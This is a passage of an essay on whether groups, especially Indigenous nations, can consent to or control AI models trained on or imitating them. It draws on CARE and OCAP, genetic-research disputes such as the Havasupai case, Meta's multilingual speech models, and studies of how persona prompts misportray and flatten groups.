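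Several of the Māori principles fill gaps in CARE. Control extends to the motives behind a system, its design, inputs and deployment, and how people interpret its output. Any Māori community a system is applied to must consent to both its development and its use. Māori may challenge an output, and developers must provide a way to do so while building the system. Māori also decide which inputs and outputs are *tapu* (restricted) or *noa* (accessible). For the museum, the protocol for the winter stories would then cover the adapter's outputs as well as its inputs.

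Calling an algorithm an application of data does not explain why authority over the data should extend to the algorithm. One explanation is that the model comes from the data. Without the 400 interviews, the museum would have no adapter, and the adapter gets the nation's voice entirely from the nation's words. But many things come from a people's words without belonging to the people. A historian who reads the same transcripts and writes a book has learned from them, yet few would give the nation authority over every page. Companies also train base models on text that includes something from almost every literate group, so if any contribution conferred authority, every group would have authority over every model.

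The argument from origin is more plausible if it takes into account how much the model depends on the data. Without the interviews, the adapter would be useless, but the base model would hardly change. The adapter can also reproduce passages nearly word for word, which a historian would have to quote and attribute. Origin is therefore a good reason for a people to have authority over a model trained largely on its material, but almost no reason in the case of a persona prompt, which needs no new text from the group.

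Tikanga in Technology's definition of Māori data offers a way around this because it covers digital information *about* Māori as well as from them. A generated paragraph on what Māori believe would then be Māori data, whatever the model had learned from. But the definition also covers a newspaper editorial about Māori and a critical biography of a Māori politician. It may be useful for deciding which databases a university should list, but it cannot by itself show that a people may control everything others write about them.

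A people may also have a claim over a system because it affects them. If a welfare agency scored Māori families with software trained entirely on Danish records, those families would have a strong claim to challenge the scores even though the software used none of their data. The Māori principles cover this case because they include systems applied to Māori. They fit the museum's adapter less well. It would not be applied to the nation in that sense, because visitors would use it, and the summary defines an algorithmic system as one whose output people use in making decisions. An exhibit for tourists might not meet that definition, and so might not be covered unless it used the nation's data. The same adapter would clearly be covered if a ministry consulted it about a fishing quota.

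The remaining ground is the claim to speak for the people. Inuit partners told Azin and colleagues that their data sovereignty includes the right to control how they are positioned when others write down and share their knowledge and language. This ground also applies to persona prompts. A museum that skipped the interviews and instructed a commercial model to answer "as an elder of the nation" would make the same claim to visitors, probably on worse evidence. This claim also distinguishes the exhibit from the historian's book. The ground is especially strong for Indigenous peoples because many fall under Salkin's exception for groups whose rulers claimed the groups could not govern themselves.

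The grounds come apart when applied to different systems:

| System | Needs the people's data? | Affects the people? | Speaks as the people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on the nation's interviews, for museum visitors | Almost entirely | Through what visitors come to believe | Yes |
| Prompt to answer "as an elder of the nation" | Only through the base model | Through what visitors come to believe | Yes |
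| Welfare software trained on foreign records | No | Directly | No |
| Speech recogniser trained on the nation's recordings | Almost entirely | Depends on who uses it | No |

Origin, effects and the claim to speak for a nation also support different powers. If the adapter comes from the nation's data, the nation has a claim to decide who may hold, copy, sell or further train it. Effects justify a say over particular uses and a way for people to challenge the results. The claim to speak for the nation justifies power over the label and the first-person voice. If the nation relied only on origin, it could recall the museum's adapter, but the museum could then use a prompt instead and keep the same sign above the screen. Relying only on the claim to speak would let the nation have the sign taken down, but it would have no say if the museum sold the adapter to a game studio as a source of "tribal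 dialogue" for an invented people.

### Groups that are not peoples

Carroll and colleagues, who include some of CARE's drafters, suggest that it could also provide a foundation for handling data about minority groups, "distinctive communities, or other collectives" that want trust and accountability. UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* goes further and calls CARE's emphasis on benefit, responsibility and control relevant to any research with human participants, especially marginalised groups. The 2025 communiqué notes the interest in using CARE outside Indigenous contexts, but restates that CARE was originally meant to uphold Indigenous peoples' rights in open data projects.

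There is a serious argument for reserving this kind of control for Indigenous nations. A 2022 fact sheet from the First Nations Information Governance Centre grounds OCAP in the inherent right of every First Nation to make decisions about its information. *Ownership, Control, Access, and Possession*, another guide to the principles, describes them as an expression of jurisdiction and a key part of self-determination, the right of a people to govern itself. A group does not acquire jurisdiction by being large, close-knit or badly treated. A town council can levy a tax and a chess club cannot, even if the club has more members. On this view, a nation's say over a model is an exercise of government, and groups that do not govern have no comparable authority.

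The distinction also applies among Indigenous people. Carroll and colleagues treat Indigenous peoples and nations as rights-holders, and Indigenous charities, businesses and health providers as stakeholders without inherent sovereignty. If an organisation run by and for Indigenous people lacks this authority, it is hard to see how an internet forum could have it. Saying that every group has "sovereignty" over its data could also do harm, because officials may then find it easier to treat a nation's refusal as a complaint from an interest group.

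It would be a mistake, though, to infer that other groups have no claims at all.

The argument shows that jurisdiction does not transfer, but jurisdiction was never the only reason for the rules. First Nations pressed for OCAP partly because they had seen others misuse their information, which can also happen to people who are not a nation. Some harms also fall on a whole group. If a genetic study of a few hundred Ashkenazi Jews links them to a disease, insurers and employers may think differently about all Ashkenazi Jews, including those who were never asked to take part. Another reason is that a group that relies on outsiders for services, or for the technology that handles its language, cannot easily protect itself by refusing to deal with them.

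In medical ethics, Weijer, Goldsand and Emanuel (1999), in *Protecting Communities in Research*, took 23 protections from guidelines for research with Aboriginal communities, covering research from study design to publication, and asked which other communities could use them. They concluded that the full list might suit a few highly cohesive communities, such as the Amish. They thought some of the protections might suit Ashkenazi Jews but saw substantial problems in applying the full list to them. Weijer and Emanuel (2000), in *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, then matched each protection to the features a community needs for it to work. Depending on those features, researchers might need to consult a community and get its consent, only consult it, or do nothing extra.

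Their method carries over to models fairly well, although they had medical studies in mind. A group can give or refuse consent only if it has an institution that its members accept as deciding for them, but a group without one can still be harmed or deserve a share of the benefits. CARE's duties of collective benefit, responsibility and ethics can therefore extend to many groups, in proportion to what each stands to lose, while authority to control extends to far fewer.

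Religious groups vary widely in this respect. Members of a small church with a settled membership and regular meetings could decide together whether to allow a model of its preaching. Carroll and colleagues report that a 2019 Smithsonian directive on digital collections recognises that religious denominations, like tribes and nations, may define some content as sensitive. That is a good reason not to train models on rites that a faith reserves for initiates, but it does not give a bishop authority over a model trained on what thousands of believers, including some of his critics, have posted online. He can reasonably control the church's archives and the use of its official name.

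Dialect speakers usually have strong evidence that language technology harms them, but they often lack an institution that can give or refuse consent for the group. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, cites findings that speech recognition makes more errors with African American English and that hate-speech filters disproportionately flag dialect features as toxic. He also warns that language models tend to replace dialect forms with prestigious ones. His guidelines would let speakers help decide what a dialect collection covers, when to release it and who may use it. He acknowledges that some dialects have no organised advocates, and in those cases he would have researchers find representative speakers through fieldwork. Those speakers can tell a developer that a model sounds wrong, but they cannot refuse on behalf of several million others who did not choose them and may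 never hear of the project.

For disabled people, the authority may belong mainly to individuals. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) borrow the term "sovereignty" from Indigenous movements, but state that they do not mean to displace those movements' political claims. After analysing 90 papers on assistive technology, they argue that designers should ask whether disabled people get to decide, and not only whether they can do a task alone. In their sense, sovereignty is a person's power to choose when to rely on others and on what terms. It would support a deaf woman who refused to let a company build a persona from her messages, but it would not let her, or any single association, forbid every model of deaf people's views. Developers still have strong reasons to consult disabled people and pay them for that work, because others have historically made decisions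 for them and because they depend on services that such models might shape.

Unlike dialect speakers, a political party has members, officers and a procedure for making decisions, so it could authorise an official model. But it has no good claim to control anyone else's model of it, because parties seek power over people outside their ranks, and those people need to be able to study, criticise and mock them. A party's officers also have no mandate from everyone who votes for it, let alone from everyone who follows its politicians on Twitter, which is how Jiang and colleagues defined their groups.

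Most subreddits have the weakest case for community control over models. People join under pseudonyms and leave when they like, and moderators have no authority over members' lives outside the forum. A developer who trained a model on a forum about mechanical keyboards would probably owe its users only honesty about the source. A forum for survivors of domestic abuse has a stronger case, even with the same software and the same kind of moderators. Its members write things they could not safely say elsewhere, and a model that repeated their stories could expose them to the people they fled.

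## What it takes for a group to consent

A group consents to a model when it decides to allow it through a procedure that its members accept for making that kind of decision on their behalf. A tribal council vote, a church meeting or a ballot of members may qualify. Developers often treat something less than this as enough.

A group's consent is separate from the consent of its individual members. Suppose 90 of a choir's 100 members each let a developer record them. The developer may use those 90 voices, but the choir as a body has not decided anything, and it may have a rule that its arrangements stay private. A vote by the choir also would not entitle the developer to record a member who objects.

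Developers may instead have consulted the group. In a consultation, they ask for the group's views and may change the plan, but they can go ahead whatever they hear, whereas a group asked for its consent can refuse.

A copyright licence comes from whoever owns the rights in a text or recording, often a publisher, a broadcaster or a university. A linguist who taped a people's stories in 1985 may well own the rights in the tapes. If she licenses the tapes to a developer, she gives up her own right to object to their use, but she cannot give up anyone else's.

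### Free, prior, informed and continuing

The most demanding standard for a group's agreement is free, prior and informed consent. Indigenous peoples have often invoked it over mines and dams. A people deciding about a dam can at least see on a map which valley it will flood. The uses of a model are much harder to foresee because they depend on who gets hold of it.

In June 2026 the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, with Aidan Pine, asked companies for "free, prior, informed and continued consent" in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*. The Council is a public body that supports First Nations languages in British Columbia, the Project is an American non-profit organisation, and Pine works at Canada's National Research Council. Their statement is about tools for Indigenous languages, but the four conditions also apply to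 anyone who builds a model of a group.

Consent is *free* if the group would lose nothing except the model by refusing. A company puts pressure on a school when it offers badly needed teaching software only in return for the school's recordings. It also pressures a community by saying it will use whatever is public anyway, so the community may as well help. The statement advises communities not to rush into partnerships, but that is hard when a language has only five elderly speakers left.

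*Prior* consent has to come before each step that the group could not undo, so a developer may have to ask before copying the recordings, again before training on them and again before releasing the model. A nation might allow training for a private trial, listen to what the model generates and then refuse release. With a persona prompt, the copying and training have usually already happened, but the group can still agree or refuse before someone presents the persona to an audience.

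*Informed* is the hardest of the four. A developer can tell a group which base model it will use, who will hold the weights and under what licence, how many mistakes fluent speakers found, and whether the model repeats passages from its training text. It can't list all the later uses. Some developers would therefore ask for broad consent to "future research", and *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review, found guidelines that recommend this. The review warns that such wording may leave researchers to interpret what the group agreed to. A narrower agreement names the use (one exhibit, in one building, for two years) and requires the developer to ask again about any other. Alternatively, the group can appoint a committee to rule on new uses. Neither arrangement works after open release, because anyone can then download the model and use it without asking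 the group.

Consent is *continuing* if the group can withdraw it later. A group may change its mind because its council changes, its children grow up, or it learns something about the model that nobody knew when it signed. An agreement that expires after two years unless the group renews it makes the developer responsible for asking again. Withdrawal is harder to carry out once strangers have copied the model, and a developer who cannot recall those copies should say so before anyone signs.

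### Why permission to collect does not cover training

Much of the material a developer would want was collected with permission for another purpose. OpenCanada's *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?* argues that permission for a community health study, recordings for a language programme or oral histories in an archive does not automatically extend to training an AI system.

A new use does not always need new permission, but the need grows with the distance between what people agreed to and what the developer now plans. An archivist could argue that people deposit papers so that strangers can use them in ways nobody foresaw. A historian of diet may read letters that a family donated because they describe a war, and nobody thinks she must ask the family again. But a model that can generate new letters in the family's manner, for any purpose, is much further from what the family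 had in mind than a word list for a spelling checker would be.

Geneticists have already had this dispute. The Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon, wanted to know why so many of them had diabetes, and in May 1990 their council authorised Arizona State University to look for a genetic link. According to Kabata (2024), in *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, the consent forms said that the blood samples were to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the researchers had spoken only of diabetes. Kabata mentions about 100 people giving blood in 1990 and about 130 over the following years, while *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* puts the total at about 400.

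The researchers found no link to diabetes. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a dissertation presentation at the university and learned about the other research. An investigation found 23 publications based on the samples, 15 of them on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The consent form had not prepared anyone for the harm the migration research did. Hank Greely, interviewed in *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, explains that the Havasupai knew their ancestors had been created in the canyon, but research on their own blood supported an origin in Asia. That affected every member of the tribe, including those who had never given a sample.

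The tribe and 52 of the participants sued in 2004, seeking $60 million. In 2010 the university's governing board settled for $700,000, the return of the remaining samples and a five-year programme of joint work. Because the parties settled, the case set no legal rule on what a tribe's consent must cover. It should still worry anyone relying on an old form. The researchers could claim permission for at least part of what they did, because "behavioral/medical disorders", read literally, includes schizophrenia. A developer who trains on interviews because a 1970 form allowed "research and educational purposes" would be in a similar position.

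The Nuu-chah-nulth of British Columbia gave both collective and individual consent to a study of arthritis, but this did not stop the researcher from taking their blood samples abroad. Kabata reports that the tribe's leaders and each participant signed written forms, and the researcher collected 833 vials of blood in 1985. He took the vials with him when he moved to Utah and then to Oxford, where other researchers used them to study viruses and ancestry. The tribe found out in 2000, got the samples back to British Columbia in 2004 and set up its own research ethics committee.

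Removing people's names would not have solved this. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that a group can still suffer harm if the samples keep the group's label. A developer also keeps the label if they delete every username from a forum's posts but name the adapter after the community.

### Meta's speech models

The best-documented dispute of this kind about AI concerns Massively Multilingual Speech, a set of models that Meta released in 2023. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes software that turns speech into text and text into speech in 1,107 languages, and can identify 4,017. Leading systems at the time covered about a hundred languages.

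Meta's team needed recordings with matching text, and for many small languages the only large supply is the Bible. They collected about 55,000 hours of New Testament readings in 1,362 languages from the websites of Faith Comes By Hearing (a Christian organisation that records scripture), goto bible and bible.com. They then used software to match the sound to the text verse by verse and discarded poor matches, which left 44,700 hours in 1,107 languages. On 54 languages in a standard test, the resulting speech recogniser made fewer than half as many word errors as Whisper, a widely used system from OpenAI. In *Preserving the World's Language Diversity Through AI* (2023), Meta presented the project as a service to the world's languages.

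The models that generate speech can make a person appear to say anything, although they do not express a people's opinions as a persona does. The team trained a separate speech generator for each language, and the recordings almost always have a single reader, often a man, so each generator tends to reproduce one real person's voice. Someone who read the Gospels aloud for his church may now hear something like his own voice reading an advertisement, and in a language with a few hundred speakers, his neighbours may recognise it.

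Few speakers of these languages helped to check the results. Except for English, the team did not require people who rated how natural the speech sounded to know the language, because it was too hard to find raters for so many languages. The team tested all 1,107 speech generators with automatic measures, including recognisers trained on the same Bible readings, so a generator could pass without any speaker of the language having listened to it. When checked with the recognisers, 85% of the generators made no more than five errors per hundred characters.

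Pratap and colleagues consulted Christian ethicists, who advised them that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. They also had native speakers of a few languages, such as Mongolian and Persian, look at words that seemed suspiciously religious. The paper's ethics section does not mention asking any language community whether it wanted the models. The ethicists could say how Christians regard scripture, but they had no standing to decide for the speakers of a thousand languages.

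The June 2026 statement objects that Meta built speech generators for four Indigenous languages of Canada from data scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, "in apparent violation of the data provider's terms". It says that Meta released the generators without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used, and that open licences let others reuse the material and compound the harm. It also reports fears that AI tools will generate offensive material in Indigenous languages or imitate community members, especially those who have died.

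The first objection matters less than it may seem, because even if Faith Comes By Hearing had granted Meta a licence, the readers would still not have known and the communities would still have decided nothing. The statement also says that Meta's employees reported consulting no Indigenous communities or speakers before release. This goes further than the paper's ethics section, which does not mention such consultation.

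Meta does not appear to have replied. In its own 2023 account, the closest thing to a defence, Meta stressed that the recordings were publicly available and that researchers had long studied these translations. The paper also cites earlier work, including speech generators for 699 languages built from similar sources. But people can publish a recording for others to hear without agreeing to let a machine learn the reader's voice, and earlier researchers' failure to ask for consent is poor evidence that it was unnecessary.

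The statement ends with ten questions for technology companies. In short, they are:

1. What does the company intend, and how does it obtain free, prior and informed consent before it builds and publishes a model?
2. Where did the data come from, and did both the copyright holders and the communities agree?
3. In light of the Meta case, what are its policies on finding data and on developing and publishing models?
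4. Do those policies follow OCAP, CARE and FAIR?
5. Does it build lasting relationships with communities, or consult them only when a project needs it?
6. Which qualified speakers check a model before release, and how does the company know they have the authority to share or verify their community's information?
7. Who decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks?
8. What prevents the release of a model that works badly, and what happens when a community objects?
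9. How does the company pay communities and share what it earns?
10. What has it done for Indigenous languages so far, and why does it want to build these models?

The second question treats a copyright holder's permission and a community's permission as separate requirements, a distinction missing from Meta's defence. None of the ten questions directly addresses whether the company would withdraw a model it had already released. The sixth is the hardest to answer because a company must find out who may speak for a people before it trusts anyone's approval.

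### Who can sign

A dispute over research on the San, Indigenous peoples who live across several countries of southern Africa, shows how difficult it can be to get a group's consent. In 2010 geneticists published DNA sequences from four San elders in Namibia, all over 80. The elders could not read or write and had given their consent on video. Three universities' ethics boards had approved the study, and the Namibian health ministry had permitted it. According to Kabata, a regional San organisation protested that nobody had sought its approval, and San leaders also objected to terms such as "Bushmen". The researchers replied that the elders had chosen the terms themselves.

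San leaders responded with a code of research ethics in 2017. It asks for fairness, care, honesty and respect "not only for individuals but also for the community", in the words of !Khwa ttu's *The San Code of Ethics*. According to The Scientist's *San People Write Ethical Code for Research*, leaders of three groups with about 8,000 members issued the code, and they ask researchers to submit proposals to a panel of community members. Researchers who refuse risk losing the groups' cooperation. The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2018) quotes Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped to write the code, asking researchers to "come through the door, not the window", by which he meant going through the San's own processes.

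But the code might not have settled the 2010 dispute. The South African San Council, one of the bodies behind it, works only in South Africa, and the elders were Namibian. Kabata also cites a researcher, Botes, who thought the geneticists should have obtained the Council's consent as well as the elders', because the elders were unlikely to have understood the study. Yet Botes found that San people in South Africa make their own decisions without reference to the Council. The Council's signature would have helped the geneticists answer critics, but it might not have meant that the San had consented.

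Some ethicists see difficulties like these as a reason to abandon group permission. In *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research*, Juengst (1998) argues that researchers cannot obtain this permission in advance, because the groups they study lack clear boundaries and clear spokespeople. In his subtitle, he calls the idea "conceptually confusing, morally hazardous, and practically useless".

His argument is strong when researchers defined the group themselves, as with "Africa" in *Modular Pluralism* or the Twitter Democrats in *CommunityLM*. Languages may also have no agreed borders or names, as Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, and a colonial frontier divides Hausa speakers between Nigeria and Niger. A company seeking consent to a Hausa model would find governments, religious leaders and broadcasters in both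 countries, none of whom could consent for all the speakers. The argument is much weaker for the few groups that can act as gatekeepers, such as the Havasupai, who had a council, a territory and a membership, and who ordered the university's employees off their land when they learned what had happened.

A developer who avoids uncertain spokespeople by asking only the individuals who wrote the texts still lacks the consent of the group's other members. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021) distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the "horizontal" relations among people who share some feature. In a shorter essay for the LPE Project, *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, she imagines letting Google collect her data, even for a wage. Google learns that she is a woman, a millennial and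 a cat lover who lets her phone battery die, and it uses this to profile other people with the same traits. Those people haven't consented, and her consent, however well informed, can't stand in for theirs. A group-specific model similarly uses a few members' words as the basis for statements about all of them.

Viljoen concludes that individual rights cannot deal with effects on whole populations and that data need collective, democratic governance. This supports giving the other members some say, but it does not show that an existing leader may exercise it for them. For groups that have common interests but no council, such as people who let their phone batteries die, her argument points towards legislation rather than having someone sign on the group's behalf.

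### Four hundred authors and ten thousand members

In the following invented case, whether a community has consented depends on the rule the developer adopts. The community has 10,000 people, mostly descendants of refugees, living in one city. Over ten years, 400 of them have written posts on its online forum. A developer wants to train an adapter on the posts and offer it as the community's voice. When he asks the authors, 320 agree and 80 refuse. The community council, which manages a hall and an annual festival, votes against by five to four. Members then vote in a ballot, with 2,600 in favour and 1,900 against.

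| Rule | What the developer may build | Whose wishes the rule overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The forum's owner licenses the posts | A model from all 400 authors | The 80 authors, the council, the 1,900 voters |
| Every author must agree | Nothing | The 320 authors, the 2,600 voters |
| Each author decides about their own posts | A model from 320 authors | The council, the 1,900 voters |
| The developer must consult the council | A model from all 400 authors | The 80 authors, the council, the 1,900 voters |
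| The council must agree | Nothing | The 320 authors, the 2,600 voters |
| A majority of voters must agree | A model from all 400 authors | The 80 authors, the council, the 1,900 voters |
| The council and each contributing author must agree | Nothing | The 320 authors, the 2,600 voters |

Requiring every author to agree amounts to a ban in a group of 400. If each author independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or just under 2%.

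Letting each author decide protects their words but may make the model less representative of the group. Suppose 100 of the 400 authors criticize the council, and half of them refuse because they fear being identified, while only 30 of the other 300 refuse. The developer is left with 50 critics and 270 others, so the critics' share falls from 25% to about 16%, and the model will probably sound more contented than the forum did. The developer has wronged none of the 400 by using their words, but the other 9,600 members are now represented by a less accurate model.

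The weight of the council's refusal depends on its mandate. A developer can check whether members chose the council, whether they gave it authority over matters like this one, and whether they can remove it. If 700 people elected it to look after a hall and a festival, it can sign a cleaning contract, but it has little authority to approve a model that will speak for 10,000 people. It could acquire that authority by publishing the proposal, holding meetings and letting the members vote. In this case, the members voting have a better claim than the council to decide whether the model may carry the community's name.

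But the majority cannot give away posts that 80 people wrote and want to keep out. The most defensible result is therefore an official model trained on the posts of the 320 willing members, with the developer disclosing who is missing. If the ballot had gone the other way, those 320 could still have published a model trained on their own posts, much as a single member may publish her own reading of a tradition. They could have presented it as the work of "320 members of the forum", but would have had no right to call it the community's voice.

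The answer would change if the 10,000 were an Indigenous nation and the council its government. The council would then be exercising jurisdiction when it refused. If the posts retold stories that belonged to the nation under its own law, the consent of the 320 authors would not be enough, because they would have no right to give the stories away.

Developers rarely ask everyone in a group for consent. They are more likely to ask one organization and, if it refuses, find someone more willing, perhaps a youth association or a well-known poet. A developer can guard against this by announcing, before asking anyone, whose refusal will stop the project.

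### Willing groups that go without

The objection is that requiring strict consent can also harm people. Meta's team argues that many languages may disappear this century and that the narrow reach of current technology may be contributing to the loss. If the team had needed signed consent from each of 1,107 language communities, it might have released models for only fifty, and people in the other communities who wanted a model would not have had one. Some Indigenous people are interested in using technology to support their languages. Sara Child, an educator from the Kwakiutl Nation, thinks rigid schooling has held back her language, Kwak'wala, and The Logic (2026) suggests that new technology may help it. Loyola Marymount University reports that Coleman, who is from the Big Pine Paiute Tribe in California, became a computer scientist to support his community's efforts to revive its language.

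One reply is that a community can refuse without affecting the others. Meta trained a separate speech generator for each language, so it could have released only those that communities wanted. This reply is weaker for the speech recogniser, because Meta trained a single model on all the languages together.

Asking a community can also be part of building a good model. From 2022, the National Research Council of Canada's *Speech generation for Indigenous language education* project developed speech generators for teachers with partners that included the W̱SÁNEĆ School Board and Onkwawenna Kentyohkwa, which teaches the Mohawk language. This approach reaches far fewer languages than Meta's did, but the partners know what the software is for and can judge whether it sounds right. A model that no speaker of the language has checked may be of little use to learners, and it can do damage where few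 fluent speakers remain to correct it. Pine and the two organisations add that exaggerated promises about AI draw money away from the slower, community-led work that keeps languages in use.

Cost is a real obstacle for some developers, but it doesn't excuse those who can afford to seek consent. If reaching an agreement took $20,000 per community, agreements with all 1,107 would cost about $22 million. Meta could pay that. A university laboratory could not, but it would not be building models for 1,107 languages. Consent may also not be the main thing holding the technology back. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age* (2025) reports that a 2025 panel with representatives of Meta and the Sámi Parliament blamed structural barriers for the slow uptake of Indigenous language technology.

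None of these replies helps a group that wants a model but has nobody who can consent on its behalf. Hausa speakers would never get a model if a developer needed the consent of the whole language community. In such cases, it makes more sense for the developer to ask the people whose voices and words go into the model, consult speakers on both sides of the Nigeria-Niger border, and not claim anyone's authority for the result. The developer should not call this group consent, because it is less than that.

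## Whether a model built by outsiders can be authentic

A developer may call a model of a group authentic without the group's consent, and the claim can be true in one sense of the word but false in another. A model has *fidelity* if its output matches what members of the group say. It has *provenance* if members supplied the words or built the software. It has *endorsement* if the group accepts it as its own.

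A model can have fidelity, provenance or endorsement without the other two. Suppose a polling company writes a persona prompt for long-distance lorry drivers, and the answers come within two percentage points of a survey of real drivers. The model has only fidelity, because no driver helped make it and the drivers' union denounces it. An order of nuns might train an adapter on letters that its sisters wrote between 1890 and 1930. If the model generates warnings against sending girls to university, which no living sister agrees with, and the order disowns it, it has only provenance. Or a tourism agency might invent customs for a mountain village and build a talking guide to them. If the villagers have never practised most of these customs but vote to adopt the guide because it brings visitors, the model has only endorsement.

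Whether a model represents a group accurately is a separate question from whether the group consented to it. A polling company therefore can't resolve the union's complaint about consent by reporting an accuracy score, nor can a village resolve a folklorist's doubts about accuracy by taking a vote.

### Two models with the same answers

Suppose the drivers' union now trains its own model on interviews that drivers recorded for the purpose, and a software company that has never spoken to a driver builds another. By chance, the two models give identical answers to every question anyone asks. Is anything wrong with the company's model?

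The outsiders' model is accurate about drivers. A journalist who wants to know how drivers feel about sleeping in lay-bys will learn as much from it as from the other model, so anyone who equates authenticity with fidelity should conclude that the two are equally authentic.

The company misleads its customers if it sells the model as "the drivers' own voice", just as a dealer would by selling a perfect copy of a painting as the original. An honest label would fix this. The company may also have wronged people by taking their posts from a private forum, but that would be just as wrong if the model were useless.

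The two models can still differ in authority even if the label is honest and the company came by its data fairly. Suppose the transport ministry asks both models about longer shifts, and both generate "We could accept ten hours if the pay went up." If the union has put its model forward to answer such questions, the ministry can treat that model's sentence as an offer. The same sentence from the company's model is at most a forecast of what drivers would accept. The union's model gets its authority from the union's decision to put it forward, so its answer would commit nobody if the union had kept it as an experiment.

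The two models also match the drivers' views for different reasons. The union's model matches because drivers made it and complain when it misrepresents them. If a fatal crash changes their minds about night work, the union can record new interviews, while the company may not notice the change. A user therefore has more reason to trust the union's model on a question that nobody has checked. This reason would disappear if the two models were guaranteed to agree forever, but nobody could find that out without going back to the drivers.

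Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) also argue, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, that even if models one day overcame their technical faults, anyone who used one in place of people would still have to ask whom they were leaving out, and why. The same worry applied to the health ministry's model of Somali immigrants, and it would apply to either model here if the transport ministry used it to avoid meeting drivers.

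The company's model lacks the drivers' authority and their corrections, but it could acquire both. If the union tested the model, adopted it and took over the power to change it, there would be little reason to prefer the model that drivers had built. A group's endorsement of a model therefore matters more than who built it, at least when the group can also correct the model. The main exception is material that only certain people may tell, such as the winter stories in the museum's recordings, because an outsider's version would be a trespass even if it were accurate.

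### An outsider's view, and a flat one

Real models built by outsiders match a group less closely than the story assumes. Wang and colleagues asked 3,200 people in the United States open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society, or what they think about immigration. The study covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The team then told four language models to answer as a member of each group, and measured whether the models' answers, taken 100 at a time, were closer to the members' own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

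The models' answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to members' own answers, though this depended on the group and the question. For questions about what it is like to have the identity, six measures applied to four models gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly more like the outsiders' in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the count was 32 out of 48 for non-binary people but only 15 out of 48 for White people. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic. When told to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 generated a passage about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is how a sighted person might imagine that blindness affects someone's politics.

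Wang and colleagues attribute the fault to how seldom writers state their own race or disability, so that a text mentioning "a blind person" may well come from someone who can see. This would also explain the poor result for White people, whose race is mentioned more often by others than by themselves. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) describes similar findings about risky decisions, where models came closer to what people expected others to do than to what individuals actually did.

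Relying on outsiders' views can also lead to different policies. Wang and colleagues mention that relatives and carers of autistic people may press for medical treatment, and that this has crowded out autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma. A model of autistic people that reproduced the relatives' view would be accurate only about the relatives.

The other fault the team found is flattening, meaning that the model's answers vary much less than the members' do. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, a hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Models often portrayed non-binary people as uniformly troubled by others ignoring their pronouns, while one participant called the matter "a bit complicated" and reported using both *he* and *they*. Increasing the randomness of the output did not help much, because GPT-4 was generating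 nonsense by the time its wording was as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues blame training that rewards a model for the likelier text. This is probably only part of the cause. If 60% of a group's texts favour a law and 40% oppose it, a model trained purely to predict text scores best by giving the two views those probabilities. The later training that teaches a model to follow instructions as an assistant seems to narrow the range of views much more. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) measured how widely models spread their probability over a five-point scale, where 0 means everything on one answer and 1 means an even spread. Models averaged 0.919 without that later training and 0.274 with it. An even spread doesn't necessarily match a group's views, but 0.274 is too low to reflect much disagreement within the group.

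### Which groups personas portray worst

Wang's team ran its models in the summer of 2023, and later studies have asked whether different prompt wording or a newer model changes the results. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five openly available models write self-descriptions for 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. The descriptions for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were less varied than the rest and had more words that set them apart from White or male personas. Distinguishing words for Middle Eastern women included "heritage", "faith" and "tradition", while those for White men included "computer", "beer" and "honesty".

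The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results. When told in English to "Think of a Hispanic woman", one model wrote 98.8% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in another language. When the researchers used a surname such as Hernandez instead, none were in another language. Presenting the identity as a short interview also reduced the stereotypes. A developer can therefore make the same group look more or less foreign by rewording one line that few users would ever see.

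Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions to compare with those of the personas, so they could show that some personas were flatter than others but not how far any of them was from real people. They did have human answers to survey questions, and on these the pattern was different. The best-performing model's answers were closest to those of Black respondents and furthest from those of White respondents. A much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, was good at identifying a group's majority opinion, but in 88% of cases it put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single answer. A politician could use such a model to learn which way a group leans, but would learn almost nothing about minority opinions within the group.

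Occhipinti and colleagues tested most directly whether naming a group moves a model towards that group. They used 43,402 ratings that 971 people gave to tweets, Reddit comments and workplace emails, and compared the spread of each group's ratings with the spread that 23 models predicted. With no group in the prompt, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile to the prompt moved models trained to follow instructions slightly closer to White raters and men, and further from Black and Asian raters and women. When told to answer as a Black person, models matched Black people's ratings less closely than they did with no instruction.

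The models' ratings exaggerated the difference between Black raters and the average rater, and showed a difference for women where almost none existed. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters judged comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but the Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated comments only 0.003 above the average, but the profile of a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

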